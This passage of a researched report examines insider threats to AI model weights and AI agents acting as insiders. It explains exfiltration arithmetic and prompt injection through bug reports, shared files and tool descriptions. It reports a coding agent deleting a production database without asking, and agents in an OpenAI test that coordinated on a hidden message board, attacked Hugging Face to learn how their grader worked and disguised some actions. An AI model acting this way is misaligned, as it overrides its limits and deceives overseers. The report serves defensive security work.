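Under least privilege, an engineer who wants to test a model's answers can send it questions but cannot read its weights, so Anthropic planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Access should be temporary for anyone who does need it. Under the plan, an engineer would have to confirm the access request on a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval.

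Two-person approval requires two people to consent to a single sensitive action. Separation of duties divides a process into steps that different people control. For model weights, the administrator who writes the rule for key release should not also manage the hardware security module (HSM) or approve requests to load the model. Anthropic's plan combined the two ideas by requiring a second person to review changes to production code, so that an engineer could not secretly add a line that copies the weights.

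Before granting access, the developer runs background checks for debts, false qualifications or undisclosed ties. Afterwards, limits on outgoing data slow down anyone who tries to send the weights out of the building. All six controls are weaker when people collude, when an emergency suspends the normal rules, or when the insider is an administrator.

| Control | Collusion | Emergency access | Administrative rights |
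|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Two people pool what each can reach | Emergency accounts have broad access by design | An administrator widens their own role |
| Time-limited access | Colleagues take turns, each within their own period | Nobody closes the emergency grant afterwards | An administrator renews a grant that should have expired |
| Two-person approval | The approver is an accomplice | The emergency procedure skips the second person | An administrator creates a second account and approves their own request |
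| Separation of duties | People in charge of different steps cooperate | One person takes over both duties for the night | An administrator adds themselves to the other group |
| Background checks | An outsider recruits someone who has already passed | A contractor starts work before the check is finished | Someone who can edit staff records marks a check as passed |
| Limits on outgoing data | Several people each send a part of the file | Staff lift the limit to move data during an outage | A network administrator exempts one machine |

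Collusion is less likely than a lone theft, and simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much less. Suppose 100 engineers can load the weights, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning hostile in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If each of 100 engineers with access to a model's weights had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile engineer would be about 9.5 per cent, and the chance of at least two would be about 0.46 per cent. Two-person approval would therefore cut the risk by a factor of about 20 if every theft required two hostile engineers. Reducing the group to 20 engineers would cut the chance of at least two hostile ones to about 0.02 per cent, because 20 people form only 190 possible pairs, compared with 4,950 for 100 people. RAND, an American research institute, includes reducing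 the number of people with access to weights among the first steps it recommends to AI developers.

These rates are invented, and the calculation doesn't account for approvers getting tired. If approvers pass one bad request in ten without reading it, a hostile engineer who can try ten times has a 65 per cent chance of success. The yearly risk is then back to about 6 per cent, and most of the benefit is lost. The second person has to understand the work well enough to judge the request, and needs the time and the standing to refuse it. When an approver refuses a suspicious request, the requester should also be questioned, so that a thief doesn't get nine more attempts.

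Approval systems also tend to count accounts rather than people. An administrator with a personal account and a maintenance account may be able to approve their own requests unless the software links each account to its owner. Splitting a key among several custodians has the same weakness if one person can reset the passwords of three of them.

Emergency access is the hardest to deal with because a developer does need it. If the policy engine fails at night, someone has to be able to repair it without its approval. An insider can wait for such a failure or cause one, for example by flooding the policy administrator with traffic. Many organisations let staff use the emergency account first and review the use the next day. Staff can then reverse a mistaken configuration, but they can't undo the theft of a model's weights. It is safer to let emergency accounts stop and restart services but never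 release the weights' decryption key. A model may then stay offline until a second person wakes up, but for most models that downtime seems acceptable.

### How long it takes to send a terabyte

Model weights have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes limits on the rate at which data can leave the secure environments that hold weights. It calls these limits preliminary. The time to send a file of S bytes over a connection of B bits per second is:

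t = 8S / B

Limiting transfer speed does not identify a thief, but it gives other people more time to notice the theft. One terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. If the developer has a 2 per cent chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, it would catch the slow transfer about 85 per cent of the time and the fast one about 0.2 per cent of the time.

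A thief can get around the limit by sending less data. The table compares the full file with smaller things worth stealing, using illustrative sizes.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Weights at a quarter of the precision | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| Changes from an older version the thief already has | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
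| 2,000 pages of documents with diagrams | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
| The file's decryption key | 32 bytes | Under a microsecond | About a quarter of a millisecond |

In the second row, the thief compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which usually makes it somewhat worse but often leaves it useful. This has to be done to the decrypted weights, because well-encrypted data looks random and barely compresses. Someone who can only copy the encrypted file therefore has to send all of it, while an engineer whose software runs inside the enclave can compress the weights first.

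The value of stealing part of a model depends on which part it is and what the thief already has. A thief can't use half of a model's layers to answer questions, though they may reveal how the developer designed it. A small set of changes to a model is much more valuable to someone who already has the original model. For example, if a developer fine-tunes an openly published model, anyone can get the base model and only the changes are secret.

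The last row matters most for rented servers, where the operator already stores the encrypted file. No practical limit on data volume can stop someone from transferring 32 bytes.

A limit also has to cover the whole facility. If it applies to each connection separately, a thief who uses ten connections needs about nine days instead of 93. A server that answers customers' questions also has to send out a lot of data. If a data centre sends one gigabit of answers per second, a thief who hides stolen data in one per cent of that traffic gets ten megabits per second, and again needs about nine days. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026, last updated 19 October) describes a prototype that checks whether outputs really come from a particular set of weights. The prototype is meant to protect the integrity of the outputs, but a strict enough version should also leave less room to hide other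 data in them.

Physical media bypass the network. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and fills in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The developer can disable ports, require two people in the server room and destroy failed drives on site. Anthropic added physical security at data centres to its goals in October because it is building more of its own data centres. It also reported that it had focused less on physical security in its prototypes of isolated computing environments.

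### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Ding's documents would have taken less than half an hour to send under the one-megabit limit, and some secrets are smaller still. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, so a developer can't lock them up as a single file. An employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen.

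RAND lists 44 ways to attack such insights, in nine categories, and proposes five cumulative levels of protection. It intends the levels for assessing what protection would take and does not prescribe one for everybody. It considers insights far harder to contain than weights.

A person who leaves for a competitor takes their knowledge with them, and no access control can revoke it. The best a developer can do is tell fewer people, which has its own drawbacks. Stolen ideas are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and staff to train a model, while someone with the weights can run the model the same day. But a well-funded competitor or a government may have all of these, so a developer should probably worry as much about them stealing ideas as stealing files.

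### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary in the current debate about insiders at AI companies comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues expanded on a 2023 interim report. They set out five security levels, each with a preliminary list of protections that would roughly achieve it. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates how feasible each is for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, and his company also built the test environments that were accidentally open to the internet.

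*Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, explains the scale of security levels. A company at level 1 can defend itself against amateurs. Level 3 is for defending against more capable opponents, such as cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that is a priority target of a state's hackers.

Insiders who act alone reasonably belong in the middle of the scale. But a state can recruit, plant or threaten an engineer, who then combines an insider's access with a government's money and expertise. A developer aiming for the top level has to plan for this combination. A claim to be "protected against insiders" therefore means little unless the developer specifies which insiders it covers and who might be helping them.

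Nobody has shown publicly how to run a leading AI company at level 5. In some of the most relevant recent work, Anthropic has tried to prototype its main research workflows under extreme security, on networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had tested prototypes, listed the controls they would need and begun to put some into production. It planned to run models for inference in isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress since the spring, though inference is easier to start with than research because fewer people need to change the software.

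### What Anthropic has promised about insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a set of protections called ASL-3 for its most capable models. They include more than 100 security controls, such as two-person approval for access to model weights, and mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. About a week before the announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop. It excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

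Anthropic gave two reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. For AI research, it was concerned about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

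The first reason is weaker than it looks. A thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model, and the developer cannot fix that with an update the way it can fix a bypass. The small number of capable employees also offers limited reassurance, because an attacker who wants to recruit one will look for those people. The second reason is sound, but it concerns a different danger.

Critics also objected to the timing and to the definition of "sophisticated", which they read as including any employee with any access to systems that process weights. The standard would then not cover theft by the engineer in the weights example or by others best placed to steal the file. Critics asked whether staff at the cloud companies that host the weights count as insiders.

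Anthropic has not withdrawn the exclusion. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, still lists the 2025 change and the reasons for it, and no later entry reverses it. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has stopped setting fixed lists of controls for future models and has used the term ASL-3 for its existing protections, which it promises to maintain or improve. An employee whom the 2025 standard excluded may still face many of these protections, but Anthropic does not promise that they would stop such a person.

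The policy is far stricter for much more powerful systems, which could automate the work of whole research teams. Their developers should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO". This is the right standard, since a chief executive can order an administrator to make an exception. But it is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic would be held to something like this standard only in certain cases, for example if it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

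Anthropic plans to keep complete records of its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems, though it describes this as a public goal and not a hard commitment. In August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. This is a fair objection to the whole policy, and especially to how it handles insiders, because the controls should also restrict the people who judge the argument.

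### The cost to research

One objection to strict internal controls is that they slow down research and make a company an unpleasant place to work. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* acknowledges that security can feel unnecessary when all is going well, or seem to conflict with a company's other goals. If a developer falls behind its competitors because its researchers are often waiting for permission, it may also lose the influence and income it needs to pay for security.

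If 200 researchers each need three approvals a day, and each approval takes a colleague five minutes, the company spends 50 hours a day on approvals, the full-time work of about six people. Researchers also lose time waiting, and approvers who handle so many requests are likely to stop reading them.

The best reply is to require approval less often. Most researchers need to run a model, measure it or train a variant, and well-designed tools can let them do so without handling the weights. If 95 per cent of requests go through such tools, the remaining 30 a day take two and a half hours to approve, and colleagues can give each one proper attention. The tools are expensive to build, but the company pays for them once, and researchers may come to prefer them. The argument is weaker for engineers who work on the weights themselves, for example to find out how a model represents ideas or to make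 it run faster. They will always need more access, so they will bear more of the burden of approvals.

Evidence on the size of the slowdown is limited. Anthropic built its isolated prototypes largely to find out how much they would reduce productivity, but its roadmap includes no figures.

Secrecy inside a company also makes it harder for staff to check what the company tells the public, and better tools cannot fix this. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share its full reports on the risks of its models with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company said that as it grew, some of the information was sensitive enough to justify tighter limits. The change means fewer people can leak the information, but it also leaves fewer people able to check whether the public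 version of a report omits something important. Anthropic has tried to preserve that check with a channel for anonymous complaints and a promise to protect staff who use it. There is a fair chance that at least one of 200 readers would speak up. If a developer cut the number to ten, it would be safer from spies, but its own executives could mislead it much more easily.

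## AI agents with legitimate access

An AI agent can hold the same permissions as the engineer in the weights example. The developer gives it an account and lets it load models, run tests and move files. When it asks for the weights, the policy engine recognizes its identity and finds a rule that allows the request, and the HSM releases the file's key. These checks do not cover what led the agent to ask or what it will do once the model is running.

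An AI agent with legitimate access can cause harm in three ways. An outsider can plant instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection). The agent can make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. Or it can pursue a goal beyond its assigned task, such as tampering with the test that scores it. The access log may look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Filtering what an agent reads does little to prevent mistakes. A warning message may stop an agent that is about to make a mistake, but an agent pursuing its own goal may look for a way around the warning.

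### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and does not reliably tell them apart. Suppose the developer's agent reads bug reports from customers, and one report contains an instruction for any agent reading it to attach the model's configuration files to its reply. The agent may follow that instruction and use its own legitimate access to send the files to a customer who has no right to see them.

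This is a confused-deputy problem, like that of the engineer who loads a forbidden model by asking the deployment agent. A token that names both the engineer and the agent prevents the engineer's trick, because it permits only what both may do:

access = engineer's rights ∩ agent's rights

The token does not record that a customer wrote the instruction. The policy engine checks only the agent and the engineer who started it, so a request to read the configuration files succeeds if both have permission.

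Rose and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2020, when they warned about the agents that help run a security system. But they said the biggest risk was ordinary errors, such as an automated tool mistaking an attack for normal activity. Their advice to retune the tools regularly addresses only those errors. Agents now do many other kinds of work, so many more people can write something an agent will read.

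*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger on high-performance computers, the large shared machines that scientists use. An attacker can leave instructions in a shared data file or in a temporary folder on a machine that runs several users' jobs. The agent that reads them holds its user's real credentials, so login checks and file permissions let it through. It can then send out data hidden in its normal encrypted requests to the language model that drives it. Network monitors cannot read these requests, and the site has to allow them.

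The 2026 work on containing agents gives little evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds. Podala Narasimha assumes that injection succeeds and reports no measured rate. He proposes a test for Kubernetes agents modelled on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. In Li and colleagues' controlled tests, all four attacks took over their target, but four scripted attacks don't provide a probability to use in the risk calculation. Even a low rate would matter, because attackers can try again. If one planted instruction in 1,000 worked, an attacker who planted instructions in 1,000 different bug reports would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

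### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The same command also deleted the backups stored with the database, and it took nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April, while some reports give 25 April, the day the founder posted about it.

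An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups with no attacker involved. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, without asking anyone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

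The agent's command to delete the database used a root token with full authority, so Railway's system received a valid credential for a permitted action. The command would have failed with a token that worked only in staging. The backups were a separate weakness because Railway's interface wiped them along with the database, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* explains. Backups that the same credential can delete protect against disk failure but not against an agent's mistake.

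Most of what the public knows comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who blamed his AI and cloud suppliers. Whoever was at fault, an agent working on a test copy could use a token that deleted production data. Crane also says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent "confessed in writing", but that is weak evidence of the cause. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) caution that a language model produces even its step-by-step reasoning by statistical prediction, so nobody should read it as a literal record of how the model reached a decision.

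### Permitted actions that do harm together

An access policy usually allows or denies one action at a time. Suppose an agent that handles bug reports is also allowed to read internal logs and post replies on a public website. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let a customer use a bug report to get the agent to copy an access token from the logs into a public reply.

Podala Narasimha borrows a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta formalised. Serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and the ability to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of these sharply limits the damage. For the bug-report agent, the ability to reply publicly is probably the easiest to remove, because a person could post the reply instead.

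Because the rule covers one session, it can miss an attack split between agents. In one of Li and colleagues' attacks, neither agent looks suspicious alone. The first copies sensitive data to a shared folder. The second, which may belong to a different user, picks up the data and sends it out through its own connection to a language model.

Limits on outgoing data have the same gap if they apply to each agent separately. If each agent can send one gigabyte a day, 1,200 agents could together send the terabyte of weights in 20 hours.

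Mistakes can build up without an attacker. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) that an agent's errors accumulate as it repeatedly observes and acts, and that small errors spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. A check on the last action in such a chain may find nothing wrong, because the error came much earlier.

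### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently of the company. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board between 8 and 13 July to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

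The agents had permission to install software packages from a shared internal service, and that was enough for them to leave messages for one another. Later they used stolen credentials and software flaws to go far beyond what OpenAI had allowed. Much of the case is therefore ordinary intrusion, except that the intruders started inside with valid access.

Several of OpenAI's assumptions failed:

- OpenAI had turned off internet access for the agents, but the package service had its own connection.
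- It treated the agents as isolated from one another, although they shared that service.
- It expected a repair to hold. The agents' activity knocked the service out on 4 July, and OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.
- It gave the agents tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

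Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents could produce the answer to any exercise. But the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The case also shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's own goals from outside manipulation. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message worked much like a prompt injection, although it came from another agent in the same test. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

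OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening. In late May, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the July outage did not realize what these signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests.

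OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, an alert about unusual credential activity led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, nine days after the agents got in, OpenAI connected them to the attack, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

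OpenAI then stopped the tests, locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training and began to build stronger isolation. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. This is much faster than nine days but still slow for agents, which would have exchanged another 250 to 300 messages and files in 30 minutes at the message board's average rate.

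OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It improved them using what it had learned from this incident, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. It also found that its models became more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these exercises when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had deliberately left these out to measure what the models could do. If the result holds up, they are an effective protection that is easy to add.

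Wijk and colleagues' investigation is independent evidence of the attack's scale and motive, but it did not cover how OpenAI detected the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its own actions, though always on a small scale. A developer therefore needs logs that its agents cannot write to.

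The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a report of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents and the break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests suggest that what happened in July was not an isolated event. But it is impossible to tell how common the behaviour is without knowing the total number of agents.

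### Giving an agent less to misuse

Many of the proposed defences limit what an agent can access. When an agent works under an employee's account or shares an account with other agents, the logs do not show who did what. Podala Narasimha gives each agent its own identity, with tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service. The developer can then trace an action to one agent and disable that agent without stopping the rest.

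A separate identity helps little if the agent can pick up a stronger credential, as the PocketOS agent did. In Podala Narasimha's design, the programs that carry out an agent's requests hold the credentials and never include them in a reply, so the agent never sees them and cannot leak them. The agent also has no network route to the cluster's control interface.

The developer can also tie access to the task, which adds a third condition to the earlier formula:

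access = engineer's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs

Suppose the engineer and the agent are each allowed to load 20 models, and the task is to test one of them on one server this afternoon. A token for the task would name that model and server and expire in the evening. An attacker who took over the agent could then misuse one model instead of 20.

However, someone has to decide what access the task needs. If the agent can request more, a hijacked agent will request it too. Some work also has no clear boundary. An agent investigating why a model is slow may need to look almost anywhere, and its token could end up granting as much access as the account it was meant to replace.

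Access rules should cover the details of a request as well as the type of action. Permission to copy a file allows both a backup and a theft, which differ in where the copy goes. Podala Narasimha puts a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway sends the policy engine the tool's name and the exact values the agent wants to pass. The AI developer could then allow copies of the weights only to its listed backup stores. The gateway also keeps a fingerprint of each tool's description and blocks the tool if the description changes, because models read these descriptions and an attacker can hide instructions in them.

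One defence against prompt injection divides the work between two agents. A reader agent handles untrusted material but has no outside connection and cannot change anything. It passes a summary, marked as data, to a planner agent, which can act but never sees the original. An attacker's text can still make the summary wrong, but it should not be able to choose the planner's next step. A wrong summary can still do damage, for example if it lists a server holding the only copy of some files as empty and the planner then erases it.

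### Attesting what an agent does

Hardware attestation reports which software a machine loaded. Li and colleagues extend the idea to behaviour with AEGIS, a system that repeatedly checks whether an agent's actions fit its task.

Before an agent starts, AEGIS gives it a profile that sets out which files it may open, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may use, how long it may run and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can infer it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so an attacker cannot swap in a looser one.

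A small program in each machine's operating system then records when the agent opens a file, sends data or starts another program. Every second, AEGIS sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks whether one agent writes to a location that another reads soon after. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends its job, or ends the job and cancels its credentials.

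Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a 256-core machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all 12 attempts.

| Attack | Median time to detection | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a shared file | 500.27 milliseconds | 68 bytes |
| Instructions from another user's job on the same machine | 500.13 milliseconds | 50 bytes |
| Instructions from a compromised tool | 500.19 milliseconds | 519 bytes |
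| Several agents working together | 500.19 milliseconds | 503 bytes |

The detection times are close to half a second because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting period. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055 per cent of the processor's time. Recording the agents' actions added more overhead, making it 24 per cent slower to open a file in a worst-case test that did nothing but open files.

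Detecting an attack within half a second is fast enough to protect the weights file but not its key. Over the example's 10-gigabit link, an agent could send at most 625 megabytes in that time, less than a thousandth of the file. The key is only 32 bytes, and every attack in the table sent more than that before AEGIS detected it. Keys therefore need a control that blocks the action before it happens.

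In a separate controlled comparison, AEGIS again caught all four attacks. A strict sandbox, a tool that inspects outgoing traffic and a tool that audits file access each caught two. A tool that separately analyses each agent's behaviour caught none. But to catch the compromised tool here, AEGIS needed an optional filter for known attack phrases, which is off by default. Elsewhere, the paper criticises such filters because attackers can reword their instructions.

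The evidence on false alarms is thin. AEGIS raised none in 42 harmless actions across six workflows. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day would trigger about ten false alarms, and some of them might suspend its job.

AEGIS replaces broad permissions with narrower ones and detects when an agent exceeds them, but it does not judge whether a permitted action is harmful. All the attacks in the tests exceeded the permissions. An attacker who stayed within the profile and sent small amounts of permitted data through the permitted connection would not violate it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is only as good as the profile, and they want a person to review profiles wherever security matters most. AEGIS also relies on the operating system and the job scheduler,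 so an intruder who controlled the machine could falsify its reports.

### Human approval and the risks that remain

A developer can require a person's approval for actions that no rule can safely judge. Podala Narasimha sorts actions by how much harm they can do. In this scheme, agents may read and draft changes without approval, but they need approval to change anything directly in production. Each approval covers one exact request and expires, so an agent cannot reuse it for something else. Agents may not delete production workloads at all. A similar ban on deleting storage would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS.

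The reviewer should see the exact request, a preview of its effects, and the agent's reasons. The preview is more useful than the reasons, because a hijacked agent can write convincing ones, but only if software other than the agent produces the preview.

The main weakness of human approval is fatigue, which is worse with agents because they can produce requests much faster than human colleagues do. If 100 agents each need one approval an hour, and a careful review takes three minutes, reviewing is a full-time job for five people. If the agents become ten times as active, the same five people have 18 seconds for each request. When agents can draft changes freely, someone still has to review the drafts, but the reviewer can choose when to read them, which probably improves the review.

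Podala Narasimha lists the risks that remain when his whole framework is in place:

- An action can comply with every policy and still be unwise. Human review may catch it, at the cost of delay and approval fatigue.
- A hijacked agent can write misleading summaries or propose subtly harmful changes within its permitted work.
- Sensitive data can leave through the connection to the model's provider, which has to stay open.
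- The software that isolates agents and enforces policies may have flaws of its own, and it joins the trusted computing base.
- The many policies can drift apart, as copies of any access policy can.

The framework has not been tested experimentally. Podala Narasimha supports it with a table of threats and controls, and with four imagined attacks. These show that he considered each threat, but not how much any layer reduces the risk. The connection to the model's provider is a particular concern for companies that rent their models. An AI developer that runs its agents on its own models can keep that traffic inside its network.

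### Do insider programmes fit AI agents?

Martin and Mercer argue that companies should apply what they know about human insiders to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways and note that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Like an employee, an agent can act on its own or under an outsider's direction. It can become a threat before or after it joins the organisation, and it tends to collect access rights over time.

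They also find counterparts for the usual precautions. Tests of a model's honesty and abilities can replace a background check, and software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour can monitor agents too. They suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, much like criminal records.

OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. One team saw the warning signs in May, but the people who needed them in July did not understand what they meant. Insider programmes exist partly to bring such scattered signs together, and a team of security staff and the researchers who ran the tests might have made the connection.

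The case for new methods rests on speed, copying and deterrence. An insider-threat team that meets weekly can investigate an employee who copies documents for a year, as Linwei Ding did at Google, but it can't respond in time to an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. Only limits set in advance or an automated shutdown can stop the fastest harms.

A second AI agent is a weaker check on the first if both are copies of the same model. Two-person approval works because two employees are unlikely to be hostile at the same time. Suppose a planted instruction has a 1 per cent chance of misleading an agent. If a second agent checked the first one's work and their errors were independent, the chance of misleading both would be one in 10,000. If both agents are copies of the same model and read the same text, it could be close to one in 100. Martin and Mercer recommend using models from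 different vendors to check one another, which should help, though models that learned from similar data may share some weaknesses. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer can test one copy thousands of times and learn something about all the others, which an employer can't do with an engineer.

Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, except in teams that people had set up. The message board at OpenAI has made that observation out of date. An insider-threat programme for agents has to look for groups as well as individuals, and the people running it should expect a group to form within hours.

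Deterrence transfers worst to AI agents because an agent has no career or freedom to lose, and it is unclear whether the law could hold it responsible for anything. Martin and Mercer propose deterring outsiders who might try to manipulate an agent, but that does not address mistakes or goals that arise in training. A developer can still hold its own staff accountable by naming, for each agent, one employee who is responsible for its permissions and has the authority to switch it off.

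Existing insider programmes are a good place to assign that responsibility and collect reports of odd behaviour, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether an agent may take each action. Those decisions need software that can refuse a request before it takes effect.

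## Attacks that threat catalogues do not list

Podala Narasimha's framework for containing agents relies on a table that matches threats with controls. Such a table covers only the threats its author thought of, so many defenders start from a published threat catalogue, which pools the experience of many organisations. But a catalogue records what someone has already done or tried. An attacker may use a technique that nobody has listed, or carry out a listed one in a way the defender isn't watching for.

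### How the catalogues are compiled

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes two of the best-known catalogues. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Both sort techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as stealing credentials or sending data out.

ATT&CK draws on the observed behaviour of hundreds of hacking groups. ATLAS also accepts techniques that have worked only in research, and since September 2025 it has labelled each technique with the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a staged attack on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. All three levels exclude techniques that nobody has yet made work.

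Anyone can propose an entry for ATLAS, and MITRE now publishes monthly updates. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies for their part in the latest phase of work in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. The list includes Microsoft, several banks and several security vendors, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The listed companies are well placed to see attacks on chatbots and business agents, but they probably see less of the techniques a thief would use to steal a frontier model's weights.

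OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes one top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for AI agents. Volunteers propose, debate and rank the entries. The lists are short enough for a busy programmer to read, but the ten-entry limit means that many risks are merged or left out. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by when they occur in a model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Because it draws mainly on published research, its coverage is stronger for attacks that academics study than for those that criminals use without publishing.

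To turn a catalogue into controls, a security team works out what would prevent or detect each technique. For example, ATLAS lists sending data out through an AI agent's tools. The rule that limits copies of the weights to listed backup stores would address this technique, and the team might add an alert for attempts to copy them elsewhere. The team then colours the technique green on a chart called a heatmap. Managers get a single number, the coverage score, which is the share of squares that are green.

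### What a green square means

A green square on a coverage heatmap may mean only that one detection rule carries the technique's label. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes a stricter measure. Feffer works at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which now divides techniques into "implementations", meaning different ways of achieving the same result. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use a command-line tool, use the scripting language PowerShell or edit the registry directly. A rule that watches for the command-line tool may miss the other two. If the rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, Feffer reports coverage of 2/8, where a heatmap would show green.

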